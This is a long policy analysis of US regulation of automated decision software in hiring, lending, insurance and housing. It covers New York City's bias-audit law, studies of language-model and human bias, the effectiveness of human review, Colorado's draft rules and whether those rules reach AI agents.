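Both Republicans and Democrats have complained about the patchwork of state rules. Cooper and colleagues quote Colorado's Democratic governor and attorney general as saying that differing state rules pose "significant challenges to the cultivation of a strong technology sector". Measurements of the patchwork's costs are much harder to find than complaints about it.

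The technology trade group CCIA projected that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion (S&P Global, 2025). Those savings would come from cheaper government purchasing and extra tax revenue from an AI-driven productivity boom, so the figure does not measure firms' compliance costs. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, estimated that fifty different state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. That was also a projection, and most states had not passed such laws.

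Estimates for individual rules are lower. The European Commission predicted in 2021 that meeting the AI Act's requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, about 4% of its value, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. California's privacy agency first estimated that its rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost about $3.5 billion in the first year, then cut the estimate by roughly two-thirds after narrowing the rules. The content of one state's rule can therefore greatly affect the total cost. According to the Colorado Attorney General, anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis of that state's draft rules, but only within five days of publication.

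Trump is right that small companies suffer most from differences between state laws, because learning a new law costs about the same whatever a company's size. If each state's law costs a vendor $20,000 in legal advice and software changes, ten states' laws cost $200,000. That is 10% of a start-up's $2 million annual revenue, but 0.002% of a larger company's $10 billion.

The laws overlap, however, so each additional one costs less to comply with. An employer that keeps records for four years under California's employment rules also keeps them long enough for Colorado. One that gives notice ten business days ahead for New York City also meets Colorado's requirement of notice before use. A firm can comply with all five automated-decision laws compared earlier, because none forbids what another requires. Their different thresholds are a harder problem, because a firm must either analyze its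 process under every law or follow the broadest one everywhere. If most firms follow the broadest, Colorado in effect sets the practice for the whole country, which is what Trump objects to.

States can also reduce differences between their rules without Congress. Many insurance commissioners have already adopted the NAIC's model bulletin, and legislatures could copy one another's definitions.

### Experiments, floors and ceilings

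Justice Louis Brandeis gave the classic defense of differing state laws in 1932, when he wrote that one state can try a new policy without risk to the rest of the country. Colorado's 2024 act is an example. It applied only in Colorado, and when the state found it too demanding, legislators rewrote it before it took effect, more quickly than Congress usually corrects its own laws.

But state experiments teach little if nobody measures the results. Colorado's required reports on enforcement will not show how many wrongly rejected people had their cases reconsidered. New York City does not publish a comparison of hiring before and after its audit law. Supporters of a national rule can reasonably reply that states have tried many different rules but produced little evidence of their effects.

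Their argument is much weaker as a case for replacing strong state rules with a weak federal one. Title VII and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act set minimum protections and let states require more. When the CFPB dropped the effects test, borrowers in New York and Massachusetts could still turn to state law. If Congress had barred states from requiring more than the credit statute does, the CFPB's rule alone would have ended disparate-impact protection on car loans and credit cards nationwide.

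Borrowers in Mississippi, which has no credit discrimination statute, had no such protection. A binding federal law would clearly benefit them, and it would not need to preempt any state law to do so. Preemption mainly helps win the support of businesses, which have little reason to accept new federal duties if they must also keep following every state's rules.

### Congress after the November elections

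The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that this will not end the patchwork but could bring a federal standard. By early December Congress had enacted none of the proposals described here. Any bill it does not pass by January 3 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

The most recent bipartisan effort has also stalled. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to guard against catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. They had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether the override would reach hiring or lending. A broad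 enough clause in a bill about biological and nuclear threats could cancel a rejected applicant's right under state law to an explanation. By the end of the month, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might not introduce a bill before the election.

Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A law like the AI Civil Rights Act is therefore unlikely to pass without his support, and a bill that only blocks state laws is unlikely to get through a Democratic Congress. The administration can sue more states and, where existing law allows, attach conditions to grants without a vote in Congress.

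## Can people find out that software judged them, and can bias be shown?

Every form of oversight depends on someone finding the problem. Opponents of new testing duties expect notices, existing records and lawsuits to reveal serious bias, and they think firms that fear being sued will test voluntarily. Supporters of required testing answer that no applicant can calculate the selection rates that would reveal bias.

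New York City has come closest to testing these questions. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which requires notices and yearly bias audits.

### What New York employers posted

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for the audits and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, mostly firms that hire Cornell graduates, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

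Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, told SHRM, the human resources association, that the law was "absolutely toothless". The counts alone do not prove that. The law applies only where the software's score dominates the decision, and each employer decides for itself whether it does. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two employers using the same product can reach opposite answers if one says its recruiters give more weight to interviews.

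A missing audit may therefore mean that the employer has no such software, has never heard of the law, reads the definition narrowly or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell which explanation is true. The students also submitted no applications, so they could not see notices that employers email later.

Some evidence suggests that employers withhold poor audit results. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that clients had paid for audits of covered software and then declined to post them. Some also thought that many hiring tools on the market, if not most, fail the four-fifths rule, yet only nine of the 386 selection ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. If 50 of 100 employers got a poor result and only five of them posted it, while the other 50 employers all posted their good results, 91% of the posted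 audits would show good results. Employers have a motive to withhold poor results, because a published ratio of 0.7 helps a plaintiff's lawyer start building a case, and a discrimination suit can cost far more than the city's fines.

### The state's review of the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. The comptroller's auditors called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department mostly waited for complaints and received very few. To find out why, the auditors phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY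 State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department had also checked 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving the independence of the companies' auditors or the data those auditors used. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified relying on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another, but declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violators without complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

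That reply is weak, because an agency that rarely looks for violations will rarely have evidence of them. The comptroller's figure is also limited, because nobody has ruled on the 17. The larger problem is that all 32 companies had published an audit, so they were among the employers most visibly trying to comply. Neither the city nor the state sampled employers that had posted nothing.

The city may now investigate more actively. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC, can issue subpoenas, which the department could use to learn whether an employer that posted nothing uses covered software.

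### What the posted audits measured

More audits had appeared by November 2024. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 of them, in 44 reports, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The earlier count gave the share of all ratios that were low, not the share of audits containing one, so the two findings are consistent. An audit reports ratios for each sex, each racial group and their combinations, which gives it many chances to include a low one. If 2.3% of ratios were low, as in the earlier sample, and they varied independently, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 38% chance of containing at least one.

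The audits' data are a more serious weakness. The city lets employers pool their records with those of other firms using the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. When there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data. In one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator, and random scores tend to be similar across groups whatever the software does.

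Gerchick and colleagues also found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose software advances 50 of the 100 applicants known to be Black and 55% of white applicants, so the ratio of selection rates is 0.91. Suppose also that another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the software rejected them, the Black selection rate would be 50 out of 150 and the ratio 0.61. If all 50 were Black and it advanced them, the ratio would be 1.21. The researchers calculated the same kind of bounds for the published ratios and found that 70% could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which they acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

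*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York City's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The city's experience shows that a testing requirement, like a notice requirement, can fail when the employer decides whether it applies and nobody checks.

### Records from a deployed hiring tool

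The best evidence on software in actual use comes from pymetrics, a vendor that shared its records with researchers. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and pymetrics then recommended some applicants to the employer. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. The vendor had no power to edit or veto the research.

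Across all jobs, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule because it is above 0.8. The researchers then tested each job separately, counting a gap only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Among the 772 jobs with enough data, 10.6% had such a gap against Black applicants, and those jobs received about a quarter of the applications from Black applicants. The share of jobs with a gap against Asian applicants was 5.3%.

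Pooling hid these disparities because jobs with small or no gaps offset the others. New York's rules allow this kind of pooling.

Records from one vendor can also reveal a harm that no employer would notice. Among people who applied for ten jobs through pymetrics, 4% were not recommended for any of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues made the same comparison for a field experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to large firms, and found no such excess.

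These results do not establish illegal discrimination. About 60% of the applicants did not give their race, the data end in 2022, and the study did not examine whether the games predict job performance. But an applicant could not have seen any of the disparities by reading a notice, and the vendor's published analysis, which used the combined totals, did not show them.

### Tests that change only the name

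Researchers without access to a vendor's records can measure how its software responds to race or sex by submitting pairs of invented applicants who are identical except for their names. Economists used the same method in a field experiment on human recruiters.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models 24,024 such pairs each, matched to real entry-level job postings, and had them answer yes or no to a phone interview. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than Black-sounding ones, a slightly larger gap than the 1.6 points among human recruiters. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant difference, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini from 2026. Most of the later models also favored women, in one case by 5.8 points.

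This is good evidence that newer models can treat names more evenly than people do. It is also evidence of a preference for Black or female names, a bias that most discussions of hiring software overlook. Title VII protects white and male applicants on the same terms as everyone else, so an employer whose software has this preference has a legal problem too. Someone who can run the test can prove such a preference more easily than a disparate impact.

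The direction of bias also depends on what the model is asked. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by about 1% to 3%. Models from DeepSeek therefore favored men on salary, although a DeepSeek model had favored women for interviews in Gao and colleagues' test. Differences by race were less consistent.

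Part of the salary gap came from wording, because the male résumés also used words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic". When the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised salary estimates in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played a senior expert. Other studies that Keita and colleagues review also differ in their results. In one, a model that scored about 361,000 résumés favored women but gave Black men lower scores. In another, adding realistic details about the employer produced gaps of up to 12 points in favor of Black and female candidates, and simple instructions to avoid bias did not remove them.

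Lending has fewer such tests. In 2024, Donald Bowen and colleagues at Lehigh University gave language models mortgage applications that were identical except for race and credit score. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to get the same approval rate. Telling the models to use no bias nearly eliminated the approval gap, unlike in the hiring test with realistic details. A bank's own model usually works on numbers and doesn't use names or race, so a different kind of study suits it better. Using US mortgage records, Andreas Fuster and colleagues found in 2022 that machine learning predicted defaults more accurately than older methods but widened disparities between racial groups.

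Controlled tests of tenant-screening scores are hard to find, partly because screening firms look up real credit, eviction and criminal records. An invented tenant has no such records, and a researcher cannot attach one person's credit file to two names.

### What an outside tester cannot see

Most of these experiments used general-purpose models and the researchers' own instructions. An employer chooses its own instructions, cutoff and job description, and any of these can change the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models and found that assertive wording in a job posting lowered women's scores, while wording that hinted at exclusion lowered non-white candidates' scores. The effect came mainly from explicit labels of the candidate's group, which real résumés rarely contain, but only the employer controls the posting's wording.

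The tester also does not know who applies, and only the actual applicants' results can reveal disparate impact. An experiment with identical résumés under different names detects whether the software reacts to a name. But a model that ignores names and marks applicants down for early graduation dates will pass every name test and still advance fewer older applicants.

Even with those results, an outsider would not know whether the employer has a good reason for the gap. That depends on whether people who score higher do the job better, and the employer holds the performance reviews. The software may also be only one step in hiring, and a fair ranking tool does not help an applicant whom an earlier filter removed. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, distinguishes the behavior of a hiring tool from the outcomes of the whole hiring process.

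### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A firm that finds a disparity can check whether another model would work as well with less disparity. Developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but reject different people. In a typical search, the developer sets a minimum accuracy, trains many versions with different inputs or with a penalty for unequal results, and compares them on past cases left out of training.

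Suppose a lender trains 200 versions of a model that predicts defaults. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the most accurate version ranks the defaulter as riskier 78.0% of the time. It approves Black applicants at 70% of the white rate. Another version scores 77.8% on the same accuracy measure and approves Black applicants at 82% of the white rate. If a different sample of old loans could easily shift either accuracy figure by half a point, the lender has no good statistical reason to prefer the first version. It should still check the second on fresh data, because the best of 200 results is partly luck.

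Firms and their critics can find it hard to agree on how much accuracy a firm should give up to reduce a disparity. In 2020 the online lending platform Upstart agreed with two advocacy groups to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, examine its model. The law firm found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants and identified an alternative that narrowed the gap. The two sides could not agree on how to judge whether the alternative performed well enough, and the project ended in 2024.

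A worker bringing a disparate-impact case may need to identify a less discriminatory alternative to the software, but usually only the vendor can build and compare alternatives. For lenders, the CFPB's 2026 rule removed the main federal reason to look for less discriminatory models.

The pymetrics records show the limits of testing during development. The company tried to remove bias from every model before release, and outside researchers confirmed that the seven models they inspected had constraints for this purpose. Pymetrics built each model from the game results of at least 50 current employees and of random people in its database. Some of the gaps appeared only among the people who later applied for a particular job, who were a different group. A firm therefore has to repeat the test after deployment.

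### Why firms lack the data

Testing for bias requires knowing applicants' race, sex, age or disability, and the law often discourages firms from asking. Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from collecting race or sex for loans other than mortgages. Federal law requires most mortgage lenders to report both, so researchers know far more about bias in mortgages than in car loans. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally prohibits employers from asking about disabilities before making a job offer, so bias against disabled applicants may be the hardest kind to measure.

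Employers may ask about race and sex, but applicants can decline to answer. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers should keep records of selection by race, sex and ethnic group, but they could keep fewer if the EEOC withdraws the Guidelines. Colorado's draft insurance rule proposed estimating race from names and addresses, which helps little with small groups. New York City's audits often omit Native American and Pacific Islander applicants, because the city lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

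### Who can obtain which evidence

| Who is asking | What they can get | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected job applicant in Colorado, from January | The software's name and role, and their own data | Other applicants' results |
| Outside researcher | A public model's answers about invented applicants; posted audits | The employer's settings and real applicants |
| Insurance examiner | Inventories of models, their data and any tests | Customers' race |
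| Bank examiner | Model documents; race and sex for mortgages | Race and sex for most other loans |
| EEOC or New York City | Employers' records, by subpoena | Staff, or a policy of looking for unintended bias |
| Plaintiff in a lawsuit | Internal documents and sworn testimony | Tests that lawyers directed; in the Workday case, customers' applicant data |
| Employer that buys software | Whatever tests its contract promises | The vendor's results for other employers |

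Those who trust notices and existing records are right about individual mistakes, which an applicant who sees the data can spot without statistics. For bias, the evidence favors required testing, because nobody in the first row of the table can detect bias and the plaintiffs in the Workday case still lack the data to measure it after more than three years. New York's experience shows that the testing requirement must use an objective criterion to determine which employers it covers, such as whether their software ranks or scores applicants, and that an agency must receive the results.

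To settle whether a particular tool is biased, an investigator would need a record for every applicant to each job, showing the software's version and settings, the score, the result at each stage, and the applicant's race, sex and age. To judge whether a gap between groups is justified, the investigator would also need data on later job performance, including how some low scorers did. Employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done. An employer could begin to find out by interviewing a random 2% of low-ranked applicants and hiring the good ones.

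Inspectors in New York could settle the dispute over compliance with a fairly small random sample. If they checked 200 randomly chosen employers hiring in the city and found that 60 used covered software without an audit, the share among all employers hiring there would probably be between 24% and 36%.

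## Does human review correct the software?

A New York employer that hasn't posted a bias audit may say it doesn't need one because a recruiter makes the final decision. Many state laws and company policies rest on the similar idea that a person who can overturn the software's result will catch its mistakes.

Supporters of human review argue that people notice what software misses. A recruiter who opens the welder's résumé will see twelve years of experience where the software recorded two. Supporters also argue that review respects applicants by letting them make their case to someone who can answer it. This second argument holds even if reviewers are no more accurate than the software.

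Critics reply that reviewers mostly agree with the software, and that their approval makes automated decisions look carefully considered. In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight they require, and that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty software.

### How closely people follow biased advice

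The most direct evidence on hiring comes from *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Kyra Wilson and colleagues. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations from the résumés of equally qualified men of different races. In some rounds, participants saw recommendations that imitated those of a biased model. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, they chose each racial group at about the same rate. When the recommendations favored one group, participants favored it too, up to 90% of the time. Some participants followed the advice even though they thought it was poor or unimportant.

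First taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status made people up to 13% more likely to choose a candidate who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

These choices were simulated, so nobody's job depended on them. Professionals might resist better, but an earlier experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gives reason to doubt it. He had 181 recruiters each evaluate 44 résumés with the help of software. Recruiters with the more accurate tool put in less effort and judged less accurately than those with a less accurate one. Buying more accurate software may therefore weaken an employer's human review.

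In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, online participants predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. Seeing a risk score improved their predictions, but they could not reliably judge how accurate the score or their own predictions were. Similar experiments on insurance claims handlers are hard to find.

The design of the reviewer's task also affects how many errors people catch. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labeling task unrelated to hiring. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged, probably because this made disagreeing more work than agreeing. Their attitudes toward AI predicted their success better than demographic factors did, and skeptics caught more errors.

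In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people planned meals with AI advice. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. These requirements reduced overreliance more than explanations of the advice did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a firm that asks its recruiters which design they prefer may choose a less effective one.

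### Where people help and where overrides do harm

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Working together improved results when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to make results worse when the AI was more accurate.

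AI can also help by gathering information for people to judge. *Better Together* (2025) reports two hiring experiments in which candidates chosen with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than candidates chosen from résumés. In another 2025 experiment, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and 17% higher retention after a month. Both projects suggest that people decide better with better information, but neither shows that a person's final decision is better than the AI's own.

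Jabarian and Henkel's results also complicate the argument from dignity. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI. But the experiment did not test whether applicants wanted a person to make the decision or to hear an appeal against it.

Human recruiters can also be fairer than software. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on a real recruiting platform who searched for candidates themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and fairer still when they deliberated more. But gender fairness is little indication of who would do the job well, and recruiters with hundreds of applications to review have little time to deliberate.

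Overrides can also make decisions worse. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. New hires stayed about 15% longer once the firms adopted the test, but managers who more often overrode its recommendations hired workers who left sooner. In a study of bail decisions, Victoria Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better.

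Whether human review reduces errors depends on how many of the software's mistakes reviewers catch and how many correct results they wrongly overturn. Suppose software gets 40 of 1,000 loan files wrong. A reviewer who catches 10 of those mistakes but wrongly overturns 2% of the 960 correct results adds about 19 new ones, so the total rises from 40 to about 49. A reviewer who catches 20 and wrongly overturns 1% reduces the total to about 30. Both reviewers override about 30 files, so a firm that counts only overrides cannot tell which one reduces errors.

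### What appeals reveal about errors

Insurance has the best records of people contesting decisions. According to the health research organization KFF, private Medicare plans denied about 4.1 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the plans fully or partly reversed about 81% of those. In the Affordable Care Act's federal marketplace, patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and insurers upheld 56% of the denials they reconsidered.

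People who appeal tend to have stronger cases, a helpful doctor or more at stake, so the 81% should not be read as an overall error rate. The same problem affects the figure of more than 90% that patients suing UnitedHealth are asking a court to treat as an error rate.

Of every 1,000 Medicare denials, patients appealed 115 and won about 93. Nobody reconsidered the other 885. The overall error rate is therefore

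E = a × r + (1 − a) × u,

where a is the share of denials appealed, r is the share of appealed denials that were wrong, and u is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If we treat every reversal as an error and every upheld denial as correct, E is 9% when u is zero and 98% when u is one. The appeal figures alone cannot narrow that range.

Reversals are also an imperfect measure of error. An insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor has sent a missing record, even though the denial was reasonable on the evidence the insurer had at the time. An insurer may also uphold a denial that was wrong.

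In 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported on a random sample of 250 such denials from one week in June 2019, which avoids the selection problem. Reviewers found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules and so should probably have been approved. If that rate also held for 2024, about 4% of the unappealed denials would have been wrong, affecting roughly 150,000 patients. None of these figures separates denials that software influenced from the rest.

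Credit reports show the same gap. For a study published in 2012, the FTC helped 1,001 consumers check their reports, and 262 of them filed disputes. Of these, 206 got a change, which is 79% of those who filed but only 21% of all participants.

A dispute also does not guarantee careful review. In 2012 the CFPB found that the three national credit bureaus passed about 85% of disputes to the lender or other company that had supplied the data, so the company that might have made the error often decided whether there was one. Figures on disputes over tenant reports are scarcer. In 2023 TransUnion and its tenant-screening subsidiary agreed to pay $15 million to settle federal allegations, including that they reported inaccurate eviction records and failed to tell renters which companies had supplied the data.

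The time reviewers spend on a case is another sign of how closely they examine it. Cigna's doctors reportedly averaged 1.2 seconds per claim, which is too little time to open a patient's file. It may be enough to confirm that a billing code is missing, but not to judge whether a treatment is necessary.

### When a human decision takes software outside the law

Human involvement can determine whether a state's law applies. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general adopted the state's rules on November 19, though they are not yet final. As adopted, Rule 6.2 presumes that software influenced a decision if the software ranked or scored the person and the firm reviewed the output before or during the decision. The October draft's test was whether the output agreed with the outcome. Under the new wording, the presumption applies to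 a recruiter who glances at a score before deciding, but not to a leasing manager who reads the software's advice only after deciding.

An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* had asked in September for objective signs of human involvement, and the adopted list includes some.

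In one example from the rules, a hiring manager interviews the candidates, reviews their work samples and sees their AI scores. The manager can probably rebut the presumption. Wilson's experiment shows a weakness in this example, because the recommendations swayed her participants even though they had other information. Interviews and work samples tell a manager much more than a résumé, so the manager may be more independent than those participants were, but reviewing other evidence does not prove that the score had no effect.

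California's privacy rules are easier for firms to avoid because they exempt software if a qualified person analyzes its output and can change the decision. The test sets no minimum review time and does not consider how often the reviewer disagrees with the software. A recruiter could appear to meet it and still accept biased advice nine times out of ten. The state could argue that the recruiter's decisions were not based on independent analysis, but it would need records of many past decisions to prove it. SIFMA also wanted Colorado's rules to depend on human involvement.

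### Colorado's Rule 8.7

Rule 8.7, numbered 7.7 in the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, covers a rejected person's right to ask for a review. The statute requires the reviewer to have training and authority, and the August draft added independence. It said the reviewer should, whenever feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. It also barred management from steering or punishing the reviewer. The reply had to give reasons specific to the evidence, not describe how the software generally works.

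A fresh reviewer has no earlier decision to defend, which should help. But under the statute, the reviewer is also expected to understand the main factors behind the software's result, and the draft did not require the reviewer to form a view before seeing that result. Buçinca's experiment suggests that the order matters, so an employer could let the reviewer read the welder's résumé before revealing the rank of 400th.

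The August draft barred automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review, and Staney reports that AI "may not assist" under the adopted rules either. This prevents a second program from repeating the first one's mistake. It may also stop a reviewer from using software to find the relevant page in a long medical or rental file, although the interview experiments suggest that people benefit from AI that gathers information. A ban only on AI scores and recommendations would fit the evidence better.

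Some reviews under the draft would check very little. In one example, a store refuses a shopper a credit card, and the reviewer confirms only that the software worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the cutoff. That is sensible if the score is accurate and the cutoff is sound, but it would not reveal a cutoff that poorly predicts who repays. The draft also treated a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful, but the hiring and bail studies show that a reversal can be a mistake.

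The August draft also partly defined "commercially reasonable", the phrase that limits the right to review. It required a firm to weigh the harm to the person, and whether that harm could be undone, against the cost of the review and the firm's size and capacity. The firm bore the burden of proving that a review was unreasonable. If the decision was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing, the draft presumed that review was reasonable unless it was impossible or could not change the outcome.

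### Business objections

CCIA argued in July that every notice of an adverse outcome carries a right to request review, so routine decisions would overwhelm firms and leave less attention for people who had lost a job or been refused one. The evidence on effort supports part of this argument, because hurried reviewers are unlikely to catch many errors. CCIA proposes a threshold that would exclude minor pricing and operational decisions. This would do little to reduce the number of reviews in hiring, where one vacancy can produce hundreds of rejections, each of which matters to the person rejected.

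Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber, objects that Rule 8.7 is more prescriptive than the statute. On the evidence, the Chamber's simpler standard of a trained person with authority is too weak, because Wilson's participants could reject the advice and mostly did not. The Chamber's legal objection is stronger against a clause in the August draft that would have suspended an adverse outcome during the review "where possible", because the statute contains no such duty. But without the clause, a successful review may come too late to help the welder.

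The deadlines have caused less trouble. Firms must acknowledge a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. AFSA noted that the August draft's timetable for responding to consumers matched the one in California's privacy law.

### Recording what the reviewer did

Staney, who has worked in recruiting for 20 years, writes that the industry tracked how fast recruiters worked but never how they decided. The August draft would have required firms to record who conducted each review, when, what evidence was available and the reviewer's written justification for approving or changing the result. Requiring reasons in both cases is a good feature, because a rule that required them only for overrides would make agreement the easier choice.

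Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, proposes similar records of the original decision in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. Firms would record at the time what the decision-maker actually considered, and separate the factors behind the software's output from the firm's reasons for acting on it. Thornhill also asks for reasons specific enough to dispute. An applicant can do little with a notice that an employer used "employment information", but can check a statement that the employer counted four months of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve.

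Written reasons can turn into boilerplate, especially if a program drafts them. Timestamps are harder to explain away. A recruiter who approves 600 rankings in 20 minutes has spent an average of two seconds on each, even if the written reasons describe careful consideration.

A firm can measure its reviewers more directly by giving them cases with known errors. Airport security agencies do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners watch. An employer could mix 50 deliberately misread résumés and 50 correctly read ones into a recruiter's ordinary work, then count how many of each the recruiter overturns. If the recruiter catches only five of the 50 errors, about nine in ten similar mistakes are probably getting through. The employer would have to remove the test files before they affected a real applicant, and repeat the test when the software or the workload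 changed.

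## Do duties written for decisions reach AI agents that act?

A firm can test human review by planting misread résumés in a recruiter's queue, but the test works only if someone reads the queue. An AI agent can question applicants, choose whom to call back and book the interviews before anyone reviews its work. Most of the notice and review duties described so far begin when a firm makes a decision about someone.

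### How firms use agents now

LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, announced in October 2024, turns a recruiter's notes into a list of qualifications, searches for candidates and drafts messages to them. In 2025 Workday bought Paradox, whose chat assistant screens applicants for hourly jobs with a few questions and books interviews. EliseAI sells landlords an assistant that answers renters' calls, texts and emails and schedules viewings.

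Lenders and insurers seem to keep agents further from the decision. The start-up Salient sells auto lenders voice agents that call borrowers about payments. In Australia, the insurer Allianz introduced seven agents in 2025 to process small claims for spoiled food, but a person still decides whether to pay. The US insurer Lemonade, however, pays some simple claims within seconds without a person involved. Most of this information comes from the companies themselves, and it covers what the products can do more than how much freedom customers give them.

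### A landlord's agent and 400 inquiries

Suppose a Denver landlord has 20 empty apartments in February 2027 and uses an AI agent to handle every inquiry by text. The rent is $1,500 a month, and the usual deposit is the same. In one month 400 people write, and the agent asks each of them about income, household, moving date and rental history. Partway through, 150 of them stop answering.

The agent offers a viewing to 90 of the 250 who finish. It tells the other 160 that it will be in touch but never writes again. Fifty people apply after a viewing, and the agent orders a screening report on each. It refuses 30 and offers leases to 20, asking eight of those 20 for a double deposit. The landlord told the agent to find "reliable tenants" and signs the leases without looking at anything else.

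The 160 are the hardest case, because nobody refused them. Human property managers also drop people without refusing them. When Peter Christensen and colleagues sent rental inquiries in the 50 largest US housing markets, managers answered about 60% of those with white-sounding names and about 54% of those with Black-sounding names.

### Colorado's definitions, step by step

The Colorado General Assembly defined a consequential decision as a "decision, determination, or action" that relates to a person's access to, eligibility for or selection for a lease, among other things. This wording favors covering AI agents that act, since choosing who sees an apartment is at least an action related to access to a lease. The law also protects people who have not applied, because it covers anyone whose opportunity in Colorado a firm evaluates in such a decision. That arguably includes people whose online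 profiles an employer's agent examined and skipped.

Other definitions in the act leave out the word "action". Software counts as ADMT if its output helps make a "decision, judgment, or determination", and an adverse outcome is a "decision" that denies or restricts an opportunity. The rights to an explanation, a correction and human review all depend on an adverse outcome. The landlord could therefore argue that letting an inquiry lapse is an action but not a decision, and that the 160 people have none of these rights.

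The argument is weak, because a firm that compares 250 people and invites 90 has, in any ordinary sense, decided against the rest. It is stronger for the 150 who stopped answering, some of whom had probably found another apartment. But even if a lapse counts as a denial, the landlord has 30 days from "making the decision" to send the notice, and when the agent never sends a message, there is no date to count from.

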